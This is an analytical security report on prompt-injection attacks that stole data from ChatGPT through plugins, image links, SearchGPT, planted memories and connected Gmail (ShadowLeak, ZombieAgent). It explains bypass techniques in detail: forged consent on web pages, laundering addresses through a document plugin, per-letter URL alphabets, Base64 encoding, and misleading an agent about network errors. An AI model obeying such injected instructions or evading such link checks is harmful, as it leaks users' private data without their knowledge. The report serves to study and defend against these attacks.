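OpenAI said it would reject any plugin that acted for the user without requiring confirmation, but it left enforcement to the plugins' developers and did not check them carefully. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, the store had 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard way to give software access to an account. Rehberger sampled a few of those 51 and found several that a web page could misuse. One, called Chat with Code, let a page make the user's private code repositories public. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that a user complained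 on Reddit that ChatGPT had posted something to GitHub unprompted, apparently by accident. Within hours of the story reaching the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, OpenAI removed the plugin because it did not require confirmation.

By the time Wu and colleagues ran their test, GPT-4 itself would ask before acting on a web page's instructions. They made a page containing an instruction to summarise the conversation in a document, using a document plugin. When GPT-4 opened the page, it described the task and asked whether to proceed. When the researchers typed the same request into the chat, it went ahead without asking. GPT-4 therefore had a constraint that treated instructions from the page differently from the user's.

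The researchers then added a few polite sentences to the page saying that the writer was willing to have the task done and that there was no need to ask for details or confirmation. GPT-4 created the document without asking.

According to Wu and colleagues, the attack worked because the system checked that somebody had agreed, but not that it was the user. A model that has learned to check for agreement before it acts will accept agreement written into the page by an attacker. A confirmation button outside the conversation would have stopped this attack because text on a page can't press it, though attackers later found ways to forge clicks in browser agents.

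### Pictures that nobody screened

Safety training restrains what the model writes, but not what appears in pictures that the display fetches from elsewhere. In their fourth test, Wu and colleagues checked whether the system examines pictures before showing them. They took 50 unethical pictures from Google Images and used their tricks from the first test to get the links into GPT-4's output. The display showed all 50 pictures, including pornography and graphic violence.

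Fifty out of fifty is fairly strong evidence that there was no screening. A filter that blocked even 6 per cent of such pictures would have had about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 50, since 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05.

This matters little when a user solves a puzzle to see a picture already on Google. It is more serious when a web page injects the link, because someone who wanted an article summarized may get a violent picture in the summary.

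### How a picture's address carries data

Loading a picture sends its full address to a server, and the address can end with extra text, such as search terms, usually after a question mark. An attacker's server can record this text and send back a transparent pixel, so the user sees nothing.

The attacker needs no special equipment to collect the stolen data. Websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so the data appears in an ordinary log.

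OpenAI introduced its first defence in December 2023, eight months after Rehberger's report and one day after he showed a consenting victim that the theft still worked. Before loading a picture, ChatGPT's web page sends the picture's address to an OpenAI server, which classifies it as safe or unsafe. The page does not load pictures classified as unsafe. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, found the design "a bit weird" because OpenAI had not simply blocked pictures from outside servers.

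This link check blocked pictures regardless of the model's output, but OpenAI did not publish how the server decided which ones to block. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger guessed it might look addresses up in the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and hoped it did not simply use a language model to decide.

Rehberger also found gaps on the first morning. He gave each of the 36 letters and digits its own picture on his server, and nine of the 36 addresses passed the check, with no pattern he could see. With these he could still spell out a short word, one picture at a time. The check also protected only the web version of ChatGPT, because each app had to request the verdict itself and the iPhone app did not yet do so. He suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, so that it would cover every app, and limiting the number of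 pictures in each answer.

### Why the link check failed

Wu and colleagues must have studied the check within about ten weeks of its introduction. They made a page that asked ChatGPT to display a picture from their server and put a secret word in the picture's address. The picture did not load, and the link was missing from the source of ChatGPT's page. They saw the request to OpenAI's server and the answer "false" in the browser's built-in developer tools.

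Yet the picture links in the researchers' first test had passed. Those addresses had appeared in full in the user's prompt or on the web page. The address with the secret word was new because the model had assembled it from a template. The researchers concluded that the check treats an address as safe if it has already appeared in the conversation.

Such a rule is reasonable against a simple theft. If an address appears in full on a page, somebody wrote it before the model could add anything from the chat, so it should not contain the user's secrets, while an address that first appears in the model's answer might. The software can tell them apart by searching the conversation for the address, which is quick and does not require judging whether the website is trustworthy.

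But the rule works only if text that arrives from outside the model also originated outside it. A document plugin breaks this assumption because the model can send it text, including private data, and then retrieve that text. The text returns as the result of a tool call and then counts as part of the earlier conversation. The check compared strings without tracking where they came from. In information-flow control terms, the private data should have kept a label identifying its source, even after passing through the plugin.

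The researchers could not see the check's code, and their first comparison was weak evidence. One of the pictures that passed was an icon on OpenAI's own server, which the check might have accepted only because OpenAI hosted it. Their complete attack is better evidence, because the check accepted an address that pointed to the researchers' server and contained private data.

The security company Imperva supports Wu and colleagues' reading. In *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, a researcher sent text straight to the link check and concluded that it accepts anything that matches part of what the user has supplied, including the user's standing instructions to ChatGPT. The text did not have to be a valid address. The two tests differ somewhat, because Imperva describes matches with the user's own text, whereas Wu and colleagues relied on text returned by a plugin.

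The check also allowed bare domain names and any address at openai.com, even if they had not appeared before. On google.com, it allowed any subdomain, the part before the main name. Imperva worried that a page on a permitted domain could carry data past the check by forwarding visitors elsewhere.

An attacker could also steal some data while obeying the rule. If the conversation already contains one picture address for each letter and digit, every address is allowed, and the order in which ChatGPT loads them spells out the secret. Each request conveys one of 36 possibilities, or about 5.2 bits, so the method is practical for a password but not for a long conversation. Imperva showed that it worked, but judged that taking large amounts of data without detection had become significantly harder.

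### The complete attack

Even when no check blocks it, a single web address cannot hold a long conversation, because most browsers and servers accept only about 2,000 characters. Rehberger had found a way around this limit in September 2023. In Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, an injected instruction makes ChatGPT use a plugin to save the conversation, for example as a document, a diagram or a narrated video. The plugin stores the result online and returns its address to the chat. The attacker does not know that address, so the instruction also makes ChatGPT leak it through a picture.

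ChatGPT tended not to "back up" a conversation without further confirmation, but it would "document" one. Rehberger sent his findings to OpenAI on 23 September and received only an automated reply.

Wu and colleagues used the same idea, but had to get the document's address past the new link check. Their attacker controls one web page and has no access to the user's account or messages. The user has switched on two plugins, one that opens web pages and another, Doc Maker, that creates documents online. The attack starts when the user asks ChatGPT to open the attacker's page.

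| Step | What passes between the components | Why the system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web plugin gives the model the page, which includes the attacker's instructions. | The user asked for the page. |
| 2 | The model gives Doc Maker the conversation. Doc Maker stores it and returns the document's address. | People often save a chat as a document, and the page contains forged consent. |
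| 3 | The model gives Doc Maker the text for a second document. The text is a picture address on the attacker's server, with the first document's address inside it. | A document may contain any text. |
| 4 | Doc Maker returns the text of the second document to the model. | The user's assistant is reading the user's own document. |
| 5 | The model gives the display a link to the picture. | The link check finds the same address earlier in the conversation. |
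| 6 | The display requests the picture, and the attacker's server records the address. | Every picture loads in this way. |

The attacker then opens the first document and reads the conversation.

In steps 3 and 4, the model writes a line of text and immediately reads it back. These steps are there only to get the picture address past the link check. The check would reject an address that the model had made up, but after these steps the address is one that a plugin has returned.

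The page also included an instruction to display only the picture. This was necessary because GPT-4 tended to explain its actions. In the earlier test of the link check, it had told the user that the page contained a request to display an image with a specific text, which would have alerted an attentive victim. In the complete attack, the researchers saw no explanation or visible picture on the user's screen.

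None of the six transfers would look alarming in a log. The web plugin only fetched a page, Doc Maker only stored and returned text, and the display loaded a picture that OpenAI's own server had approved. A reviewer of any one component would have had no reason to object without knowing what the others were doing.

The attack relied on three of the five weaknesses that the researchers had tested: the model wrote picture links when a web page told it to, it accepted forged consent, and the link check was flawed. The attack did not need the other two, which were the leftover files in the sandbox and the lack of picture screening. It also required that Doc Maker let anyone with a document's address read the document, which Wu and colleagues do not list as a missing constraint. If Doc Maker had required the owner's password, the stolen address would have been useless to the attacker. OpenAI did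 not run Doc Maker, so the safety of its product depended partly on another company's decision.

A sound rule at any one of these points would have broken the chain, but an attacker can look for another route. An authenticated confirmation before step 2, like Zapier's, would have stopped the conversation from being copied into a document without the user's knowledge. It would not have prevented the slower theft of a password through one picture per letter, because that attack does not use a document.

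### Eight successes with eight plugins

The main test used a web plugin called WebPilot. Wu and colleagues then repeated the attack with the eight most popular plugins for reading web pages, and it succeeded with all of them. This shows that the weakness was not one developer's mistake, because any plugin that accurately returned the page's contents also passed on the attack.

The researchers report one outcome for each plugin and do not say how often they tried, so their results do not give an attack success rate. Even if we treat the eight outcomes as independent trials, an attack that works only 69 per cent of the time would succeed eight times in a row in about one in twenty such experiments (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The trials were not really independent, because they all used the same model and the same link check. Samoilenko had found that a prompt that worked once could fail the next time,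 so reporting ten or twenty attempts per plugin would have been more informative.

The study covers one product during one short period and excludes systems built differently from OpenAI's. The victim also had to open the attacker's page through ChatGPT with a document plugin switched on. Plugins were a beta feature for paying subscribers, so most ChatGPT users at the time were not exposed to this exact attack.

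The attacker also could not take older chats, because the instructions covered only the history of the current conversation. The researchers say the method handles histories of any length, because the conversation goes into the document and only the document's address has to fit into the picture link. But they demonstrated it on a conversation short enough to fit in a screenshot.

These limits do little to weaken the demonstration that the theft was possible, since one success would have been enough. But because of them, the study can't be used to estimate how many users were at risk.

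### Remedies and repairs

Wu and colleagues leave the design of a full defence to others but outline two remedies. The first is an output filter, in which a detector would examine what the model writes and ordinary software would clean or withhold anything harmful or sensitive. They suggest training the detector on attacks to make it harder to fool.

This could have caught the violent pictures, and perhaps a password in a web address. It is less convincing against their own attack, in which the picture link contained the address of a document, which looks like a random string of letters and digits. A detector that searches for private information would find none in the link, because that information is in the document. To detect the danger, it would have to determine that the document contains the user's chat and that anyone can open it.

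Their second remedy is to label every piece of text with its origin, such as the user or a website, and to train the model to ignore all instructions from outside sources. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which came later in 2024, trains models to do something similar. The remedy addresses the first step of the attack, where the model obeys the web page, and would also lead the model to reject consent that comes from a website. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore outside instructions, and a complete ban on them would also prevent legitimate uses, such as following an installation guide at the user's request.

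Neither proposal fixes the link check itself. That required ordinary software that could better detect whether an address could contain private data.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, but their paper mentions no reply. The exact attack stopped working when OpenAI removed plugins. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, users could not start new conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April. In a statement quoted by KnowTechie, OpenAI said it was winding plugins down because users and builders had taken up GPTs. It did not present the change as a security measure.

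The flaw in the link check and the gaps in its coverage lasted longer. According to Rehberger, OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. In the meantime, researchers had bypassed it in other ways. For example, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reported a bypass that used forwarding links on bing.com.

OpenAI described the new rule in January 2026. A crawler, a separate program with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, records the addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it. Otherwise, it must look for another source or show the user a warning before loading the address.

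The old rule and the new one both depend on whether an address existed before the model used it, but the old rule checks the conversation and the new one checks the crawler's record. An attacker who can influence a conversation can add an address to it, as the second document did, but nothing in the conversation can change the crawler's record. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, the picture address contained the address of a document that had existed for only a few seconds, so the crawler could not have seen that picture address before.

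OpenAI considered using a list of trusted websites, as Microsoft had done for pictures in Bing Chat, but decided that it was not enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so data sent to a trusted site can end up on an attacker's server. A strict list would also trigger frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. A short list was enough for Bing Chat because the list applied only to pictures, whereas ChatGPT has to open pages all over the web.

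The new rule still has exceptions and gaps. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an address that the user types into the chat apparently still counts as safe for that conversation. This is less risky than the old rule because a web page cannot type for the user, but Samoilenko's clipboard trick shows how an attacker's text can get into a user's message.

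An attacker can also still spell out a secret by making ChatGPT load one address per character. The addresses now have to be in OpenAI's index, but a medium-sized blog probably has 36 indexed pages, and someone with thousands of pages could assign a whole word to each. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT refuse to load the same address twice in one session, or keep a copy of the page for a few minutes instead of requesting it again. Either measure would make it hard to send a word with a repeated letter, such as "password".

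Permiso's *ChatGPhish* reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT still loaded pictures from outside servers when they appeared on a page it was summarising. Loading a picture revealed the reader's IP address and the time of reading to the picture's owner, but not the text of the chat.

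## ChatGPT search and memory: separating the browsing model from the user's data (2024–2025)

The link check controls what leaves ChatGPT. Another way to prevent data theft is to let only a model without access to private data read untrusted web pages. ChatGPT seemed to work this way by late 2024, according to researchers at the security company Tenable. They still extracted private data, and Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes the seven flaws and techniques they combined in their attacks.

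### A browsing model with nothing to steal

To open a page, ChatGPT's main model calls a web tool. Tenable concluded that the tool hands the page to a second language model, SearchGPT, which reads it and writes an answer. ChatGPT sometimes shows this answer unchanged and sometimes rewrites it to fit the user's question. The main model has the conversation and the user's memories in its context. SearchGPT has neither, so it has none of the user's secrets to send even if it follows a page's instruction to send them somewhere.

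The researchers inferred all this without seeing OpenAI's software. The assistant called itself ChatGPT in conversation and SearchGPT while browsing, and its browsing reply ignored a saved memory that replies should include emojis. A single model run a second time, with a different system prompt and no memories, would behave the same way. The difference hardly matters for security, because a model can only leak text in its context. OpenAI's purpose is also a guess. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes the isolation as "presumably intended" to reduce the risk from injected instructions.

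If Tenable is right, software decides what text SearchGPT receives, and no wording on a web page can change that. This separation protects the user's data but not the answer. Tenable found ChatGPT extremely susceptible to prompt injection while browsing, and in one demonstration a comment under a blog post made SearchGPT end its summary with a link to a malicious site. The attack required no private data, but the user had to trust ChatGPT enough to click the link.

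### How the instructions reached the main model

To steal user data, the researchers had to influence ChatGPT's main model, but they could only plant text where SearchGPT would read it. So they planted an instruction that made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for the main model. That answer became part of the conversation, which the main model rereads before every reply. When the user sent another message, the main model followed the instructions. Tenable calls this technique "Conversation Injection".

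Suppose a stranger leaves such a comment on the town's page about the swimming pool. The user asks for the opening hours, and SearchGPT returns them with the attacker's instructions underneath. She then asks whether the pool has a café. The model that answers the second question has the attacker's text, her memories and her earlier messages together in its context.

The text had also gained credibility by moving from the web page into the conversation, where it looked like something the assistant had written. As outside content, it had no authority by default under OpenAI's chain of command. The document plugin in the attack by Wu and colleagues had similarly disguised the origin of an address.

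OpenAI had apparently restricted the browsing model's inputs but had no effective rule for its outputs. Isolating one component does not protect the user's data if another component with access to that data later acts on the first one's output without checking it.

About 20 months before Tenable's first report, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. It also stated the missing rule, that unfiltered text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one. Ordinary software between the two models stores each piece of untrusted text under a name. The privileged model can request a summary of item 1, then have the software show the user that summary, stored as item 2, without reading either.

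Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list, because software can check that the choice is on the list before passing it on. For the pool, the list might be "open", "closed" and "not stated", none of which can contain an instruction.

Under Willison's rule, a user who wanted to discuss a summary would be talking to a model that had never seen it. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text through makes the whole effort useless. ChatGPT lets people discuss web pages as freely as anything else, and OpenAI would have had to give up some of that freedom to follow his rule.

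### Ways in: comments, search results and links

Comment sections are convenient for attackers, who can leave instructions there without owning the website or breaking into it. Tenable tested this only on its own blogs, leaving instructions in the comments and asking ChatGPT to summarise the posts. SearchGPT processed the comments as part of the page and followed the instructions in them. In principle an attacker could do this on any popular site, though moderators might delete the comment.

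Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a zero-click version of that attack, in which the user only asks a question and ChatGPT, rather than the user, chooses the attacker's page. The researchers built a site about a group called the LLM Ninjas. Because a page full of instructions to an AI might rank badly in Microsoft's Bing, one of the sources ChatGPT relied on, the site showed that page only to OpenAI's crawler, which it recognised by details in the crawler's requests, and showed ordinary visitors a normal page. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, the answer contained the text they had planted.

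Tenable's researchers had chosen an obscure subject with a distinctive name, so their site had little competition. An attacker who wanted to reach everyone who asks about mortgages would have to outrank banks and newspapers. Still, Tenable is right that search ranking is not a security boundary, since it measures relevance and popularity.

The third attack bypasses the browsing model. ChatGPT accepts links that open it with a prompt already filled in, and Tenable found that it submitted the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The main model therefore received the attacker's words as if the user had typed them. Tenable rated this flaw "high" and the others for which it published a rating "medium". The higher rating seems fair, since the text carried the user's authority and isolating SearchGPT did nothing to stop it.

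### Text that the user could not see

The researchers hid the instructions to steal data at the end of SearchGPT's answer by using a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks. In Markdown, a code block starts with a line that can name the programming language, and the website left out everything after the first word on that line. They made SearchGPT put its instructions there, so the user saw a harmless summary while the main model received the full, unformatted text. A user would have noticed the instructions only after copying the answer and pasting it elsewhere.

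The user was the last person who could have stopped the attack, but a normally cosmetic bug that dropped part of a line left them with no reason to abandon the conversation before sending the next message.

### A trusted domain that leads elsewhere

The main model now had the instructions and the private data, but it still had to get the data past the link check. Tenable found that the check always approved addresses on bing.com. Each Bing search result links to an address on bing.com that records the click and then forwards the visitor to the listed website. So every website in Bing's index, including an attacker's, had an address that the check approved.

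An attacker cannot alter these forwarding addresses to add stolen text. The researchers instead got Bing to index a separate page for each letter and had ChatGPT load the matching pictures in the order that spelled out the text. Rehberger had used this slow method in 2023.

Rehberger had meanwhile found a faster way to send data out through other trusted domains. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, he lists what an attacker needs: a domain that passes the link check, a way to send it data in an ordinary page request, and access to a record of what arrived. The code-hosting site GitHub passed the check, but its users can't see its server logs, so an attacker could use it to deliver instructions but not to collect data. Microsoft's cloud storage service met all three conditions, since anyone can open an account there and read the log of requests to it. An attacker could therefore put whole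 sentences into an address without using forwarding or an alphabet.

Both gaps exist because the check evaluates an address by the company that owns the domain, which does not show who will read the request.

Rehberger reported the storage gap to OpenAI in October 2024, but it still worked in 2025, when he used it in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then the gap exposed more data, because OpenAI had started to include material from the user's recent conversations in the system prompt. A single malicious PDF could leak what the user had discussed in other chats. According to Embrace The Red, the stricter link check that OpenAI introduced around August 2025 stopped this attack.

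### Memories that outlast the conversation

Conversation Injection ends with the conversation, so an attacker who wants to keep stealing data has to get an instruction into ChatGPT's memory. The main model saves memories by calling a tool, either at the user's request or when it selects a detail as worth keeping. The software then adds all saved memories to the system prompt of every later conversation, so a planted memory keeps appearing there as information about the user, even after the web page is gone.

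Rehberger had tried this in May 2024, soon after the feature appeared. According to Embrace The Red, a document from a connected cloud drive or an uploaded picture could write memories. One document could create dozens of false memories, and another could delete all the real ones. Web pages were harder to use. ChatGPT read his page but at first refused to call the memory tool, and he wondered whether OpenAI had added a fixed rule against using tools after reading outside content. Different wording worked, which showed there was no such rule. When the page included instructions to create a picture as well as a memory, ChatGPT did both at least two or three times, but not every time.

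OpenAI closed his report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. That distinction is hard to defend because, although the model misbehaved, the product let a stranger's document change data stored in the user's account, and no software checked whether the user wanted the change.

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a complete attack that combined a planted memory with the leak through displayed pictures, as described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The leak still worked in OpenAI's new Mac app, which, like the iPhone app before it, did not use the link check. After the victim opened a malicious page once, ChatGPT saved an instruction to put every message and reply into the address of an invisible picture. This sent each new conversation to Rehberger's server. His original wording stopped working in July, but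 he soon found another that worked.

OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app stopped data from being sent out, but web pages and documents could still write memories. According to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024), OpenAI had extended memory to free users at the start of that month.

Rehberger extended the attack at the Black Hat Europe conference that December. His planted memory made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a public website at the start of later conversations. An attacker no longer had to decide in advance what to steal, and could give the same victim's ChatGPT different instructions every day. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory, and that software disable automatic tool calls once a conversation contains untrusted content.

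Tenable's contribution was to reach the memory through the isolated model. SearchGPT could not write memories itself, but it could pass on an instruction that made ChatGPT write one. The planted memory stated that the user wanted every reply to leak data, and the replies sent that data out through the Bing addresses.

### What worked on which model, and what OpenAI fixed

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o, then repeated part of it on the newer GPT-5. It published four complete demonstrations.

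| Demonstration | What the victim does | Shown on GPT-4o | Shown on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious link in a summary | Asks for a summary of a blog post and clicks the link | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of private data after a planted comment | Asks for a summary, then sends another message | No | Yes |
| Manipulated answer through search results | Asks a question | Yes | Yes |
| Planted memory that leaks every conversation | Falls for any of the injections, then keeps using ChatGPT | Yes | No |

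A "no" means only that Tenable did not publish a demonstration of that combination, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 resisted planted memories. Each "yes" records a demonstration, not a measured attack success rate, so the table cannot show whether GPT-5 was harder to fool than GPT-4o. It does show that using a better model did not remove the vulnerabilities in the surrounding system.

The clearest repair was for links that submitted their own prompts. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) dates the report of this flaw to April 2025. OpenAI announced a fix for all users on 30 April, but six days later Tenable found that the attack still worked, and OpenAI asked the researchers for ideas. In July, OpenAI changed the link check and began using a browser signal that indicates whether another website sent the visitor. The new check is a fixed rule,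 and it rightly depends on who caused the prompt to be sent.

The other reports took longer. In December 2024, Tenable struggled to submit its report on the memory attack because OpenAI kept referring it to a bug-bounty platform that Tenable said it could not use. Tenable then asked for updates six times by mid-March 2025 and recorded no reply. When Tenable published its advisories on the memory attack, the search results and the Bing addresses, OpenAI had fixed none of the three. By November 2025, OpenAI had fixed some of the seven findings, as SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* also reported, but others still worked on GPT-5. Neither account fully lists which ones were fixed.

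The timing of the Bing repair is also unclear. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about when OpenAI made the link check stricter. Either Tenable ran its GPT-5 tests before the change took effect, or the change did not yet cover Bing's forwarding addresses. The crawler-based rule that OpenAI described in January 2026 covers them in principle, because it checks the exact address and not just the domain. OpenAI added that the rule does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The rule limits what data can leak through an address, and the route from a web page through SearchGPT to the main model is a separate problem.

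### Planted memories after 2025

Companies soon began trying to plant memories for profit. Microsoft (2026), which also sells security products, examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence an assistant's memory. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and law. Their websites offered a button to summarise the page with AI, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The companies stole no data in these cases, but a person who later asks for investment advice may get a recommendation influenced by an advertiser.

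Paz (2025), in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, reported that an attacker could write to a victim's ChatGPT memory without prompt injection, by using a malicious web page to make the victim's browser send ChatGPT a forged request under the victim's own login. This kind of forgery is an old web attack, and training the model to distrust web pages would not stop it. Paz's employer at the time, the security company LayerX, withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot easily judge the claim.

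Newer models still accept false memories from documents. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other texts to test whether an assistant would save an invented fact about its user. In a test system modelled on ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of invented preferences and beliefs, and 91.5 per cent of memories meant to change its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 and 6.5 per cent respectively. On the real ChatGPT website, with GPT-5.4, the attack worked in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers chose those cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that the product is vulnerable but doesn't measure how often an untried attack would work.

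When a planted memory about GPT-5.5's actions was in context, it changed the model's behaviour in 79 per cent of later tasks on a related subject but only 13 per cent of unrelated ones. A false preference for one supplier is therefore likely to matter when the user goes shopping. An order to leak every conversation is harder to make work because it must also affect unrelated subjects. The researchers also found that data theft was among the more difficult goals to plant.

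They then tested defences that rely on the prompt. Telling GPT-5.5 not to form memories from outside content reduced the share of false memories it saved only from 99.8 to 94.6 per cent. Adding markers around the outside content cut the share to 1.8 per cent, or 2.6 per cent against attackers who had adapted to the defence. Results were less consistent for other models. With an automatically refined instruction, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 saved 6.2 per cent of the false memories, but 64.6 per cent once the attackers adapted.

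Deleting one suspicious entry may not be enough to remove a planted memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted a malicious instruction into a single tool result and tracked it through up to 60 tasks. They tested five open-source memory systems, not ChatGPT's own, and all five could store the instruction and act on it later. In some runs, the agent carried out the instruction and then saved a record of its actions that repeated the instruction, so a user who deleted the original entry would still have a copy in memory.

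## ChatGPT with connected email: successive rules on which links it may open (2025–2026)

An attacker who plants a memory in ChatGPT has to wait until the user says something worth stealing, but a connected mailbox may already hold years of private correspondence, and anyone who knows the email address can send a message to it. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users could let it search the web and read their Gmail in the same task, which gave one agent access to private data, text from strangers and a way to contact outside servers. Whether an attacker could steal the data then depended largely on which URLs the agent could open. OpenAI restricted these in stages over the following year, but researchers kept finding ways to get at least some data past the restrictions.

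### An email that made OpenAI's servers leak

Radware, a security company, created the personnel email that fooled ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests, and its *ShadowLeak* describes the whole attack. The attacker can write the email's instructions in tiny or white-on-white letters to hide them from a human reader. When Deep Research goes through the day's emails, it takes the employee's name and home address from a genuine message and opens a URL on the attacker's server that ends with those details. The victim approves nothing and sees nothing unusual on the screen.

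In the earlier thefts through images, the victim's own computer sent the data out when it displayed the image, so an employer who filtered outgoing traffic had a chance of noticing. Deep Research opens pages with a tool that runs on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer communicates only with OpenAI. The employer has no record of the leak and cannot filter it, so only OpenAI could have enforced a rule on that transfer.

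OpenAI had been checking image URLs since December 2023, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the URLs the agent opened itself. In Wu and colleagues' framework, transfers from the language model to the display and to the web tool are separate interactions. OpenAI had restricted the first but apparently not the second, although the same URL carries the same data by either route.

### How Radware got past the model's refusals

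Deep Research resisted several of Radware's attempts to trick it. The first email openly told the agent to send personal details to an outside address, and it refused. The second claimed that the user had asked for the transfer, but the agent detected the inconsistency. When the researchers gave it a suspicious address, it looked the address up in a search engine instead of opening it.

They then asked the agent about its tools, learned that one of them opened URLs directly, and told the agent to use it. They could also read parts of the model's reasoning, which showed them where each attempt had gone wrong. Displaying a model's reasoning so that users can check its work therefore also helps attackers correct failed attacks.

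Some requests now reached the attacker's server and others failed. Radware attributed the failures to "soft security restrictions" that gave different results from one run to the next, and got past them by falsely telling the agent that the failures were network problems and asking it to try again. Retrying would not have worked against a fixed rule, which gives the same result for the same address every time, so whatever blocked the requests probably relied on a model's judgement.

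Even then, the agent sometimes opened the address but left out the personal details. So Radware told it to convert the details to Base64 first, and described this as a security measure. Base64 is a standard way to write any data using 64 ordinary characters, and anyone can reverse it without a key. According to Radware, this worked because the software beneath the model received only a harmless-looking string. The model may also have been more likely to send details that no longer looked like a name. Either way, a rule that searches addresses for private details fails if an attacker can get the model to encode them first.

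Radware reports that this version succeeded in 100 per cent of "repeated tests", but does not say how many it ran. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory for businesses, reports that a simple instruction with a plain address worked roughly half the time, and that adding a note of urgency and an official-looking address raised the rate considerably. OpenAI's figure of 50 per cent is for the more elaborate email, with one particular user request. The two companies may have tested different versions of the model or the email. The difference in success rates matters little to an attacker, who can send another email for free.

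Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers and marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

Radware suggests two defences, which are less convincing than its attack. The first is to strip hidden text from emails before the assistant reads them. Radware itself considers this of limited use here, and the personnel email would have seemed plausible even with all its text visible. The second is to monitor whether the agent's actions still match what the user wanted, a kind of protection that Radware sells. The monitor would have to judge whether looking up a new employee is part of a task about a new employee process, which the model judged wrongly.

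### Only addresses given exactly

After OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, Radware found that ChatGPT would open links only exactly as given and refused to add anything to the end of them, even when explicitly instructed to. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes this restriction as OpenAI's response to the attack. Radware could observe only ChatGPT's behavior, so it is unclear whether software enforced the rule or the model had learned it.

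The exact-address rule has an advantage over searching for private details because nobody has to recognise them. The model may not attach a name to an address, whether the name is in plain text, Base64 or a newly invented code. The rule also closed a large leak. An address of 2,000 characters, about the most that many servers accept, can carry about 1,500 characters of text encoded in Base64, enough for a fairly long email in a single request.

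But the rule did not restrict who could supply the address. An attacker's email can contain any number of addresses, and ChatGPT received all of them "exactly as provided". The 2023 link check had a similar weakness, since it approved any address that had already appeared in the conversation.

### One address for every letter

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes how Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, used this freedom. The attacker's email contains a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT reads the email when the user asks it to do something with Gmail. Following the email's instructions, it finds a piece of private information, converts it to lower case and opens the addresses that spell it out. The attacker reads the information from the log of the server at those addresses.

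Every request complied with the exact-address rule because ChatGPT chose addresses without altering them. Rehberger and Imperva had used such alphabets of addresses against the link check for pictures in 2023 and 2024. ZombieAgent applied the method to the web tool, so the requests came from OpenAI's servers, as in ShadowLeak. Radware also got a version with pictures to work but found it less reliable and easier to block.

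The rule limited how much information each request could leak. When the model opens one of *N* addresses, the attacker learns only which one it chose, which is at most log₂ *N* bits. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, *N* is 37, so each request carries at most about 5.2 bits. Radware's example, a name of nine characters including the space, takes nine requests, which can carry at most 9 × 5.21, or about 47 bits. The true amount is somewhat lower because some letters are much more common in names than others, which lets an attacker guess part of the name.

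If a rule lets the model choose among *N* addresses on a server that the attacker can watch, *k* requests can carry up to *k* log₂ *N* bits, regardless of what the addresses look like or how the software approved them. A rule on the form of addresses can only reduce *N*.

The rule still limits how much an attacker can steal with each request. Before it, a model could have sent the nine characters in one request. To do the same with ready-made addresses, the attacker would have to prepare one for each of the 37⁹, or about 130 trillion, possible strings. So the attacker has to send characters one at a time or in small groups. With Radware's alphabet, a 2,000-character email would take 2,000 requests, which OpenAI would almost certainly notice if it looked, but a password or a bank card number would take fewer than 20.

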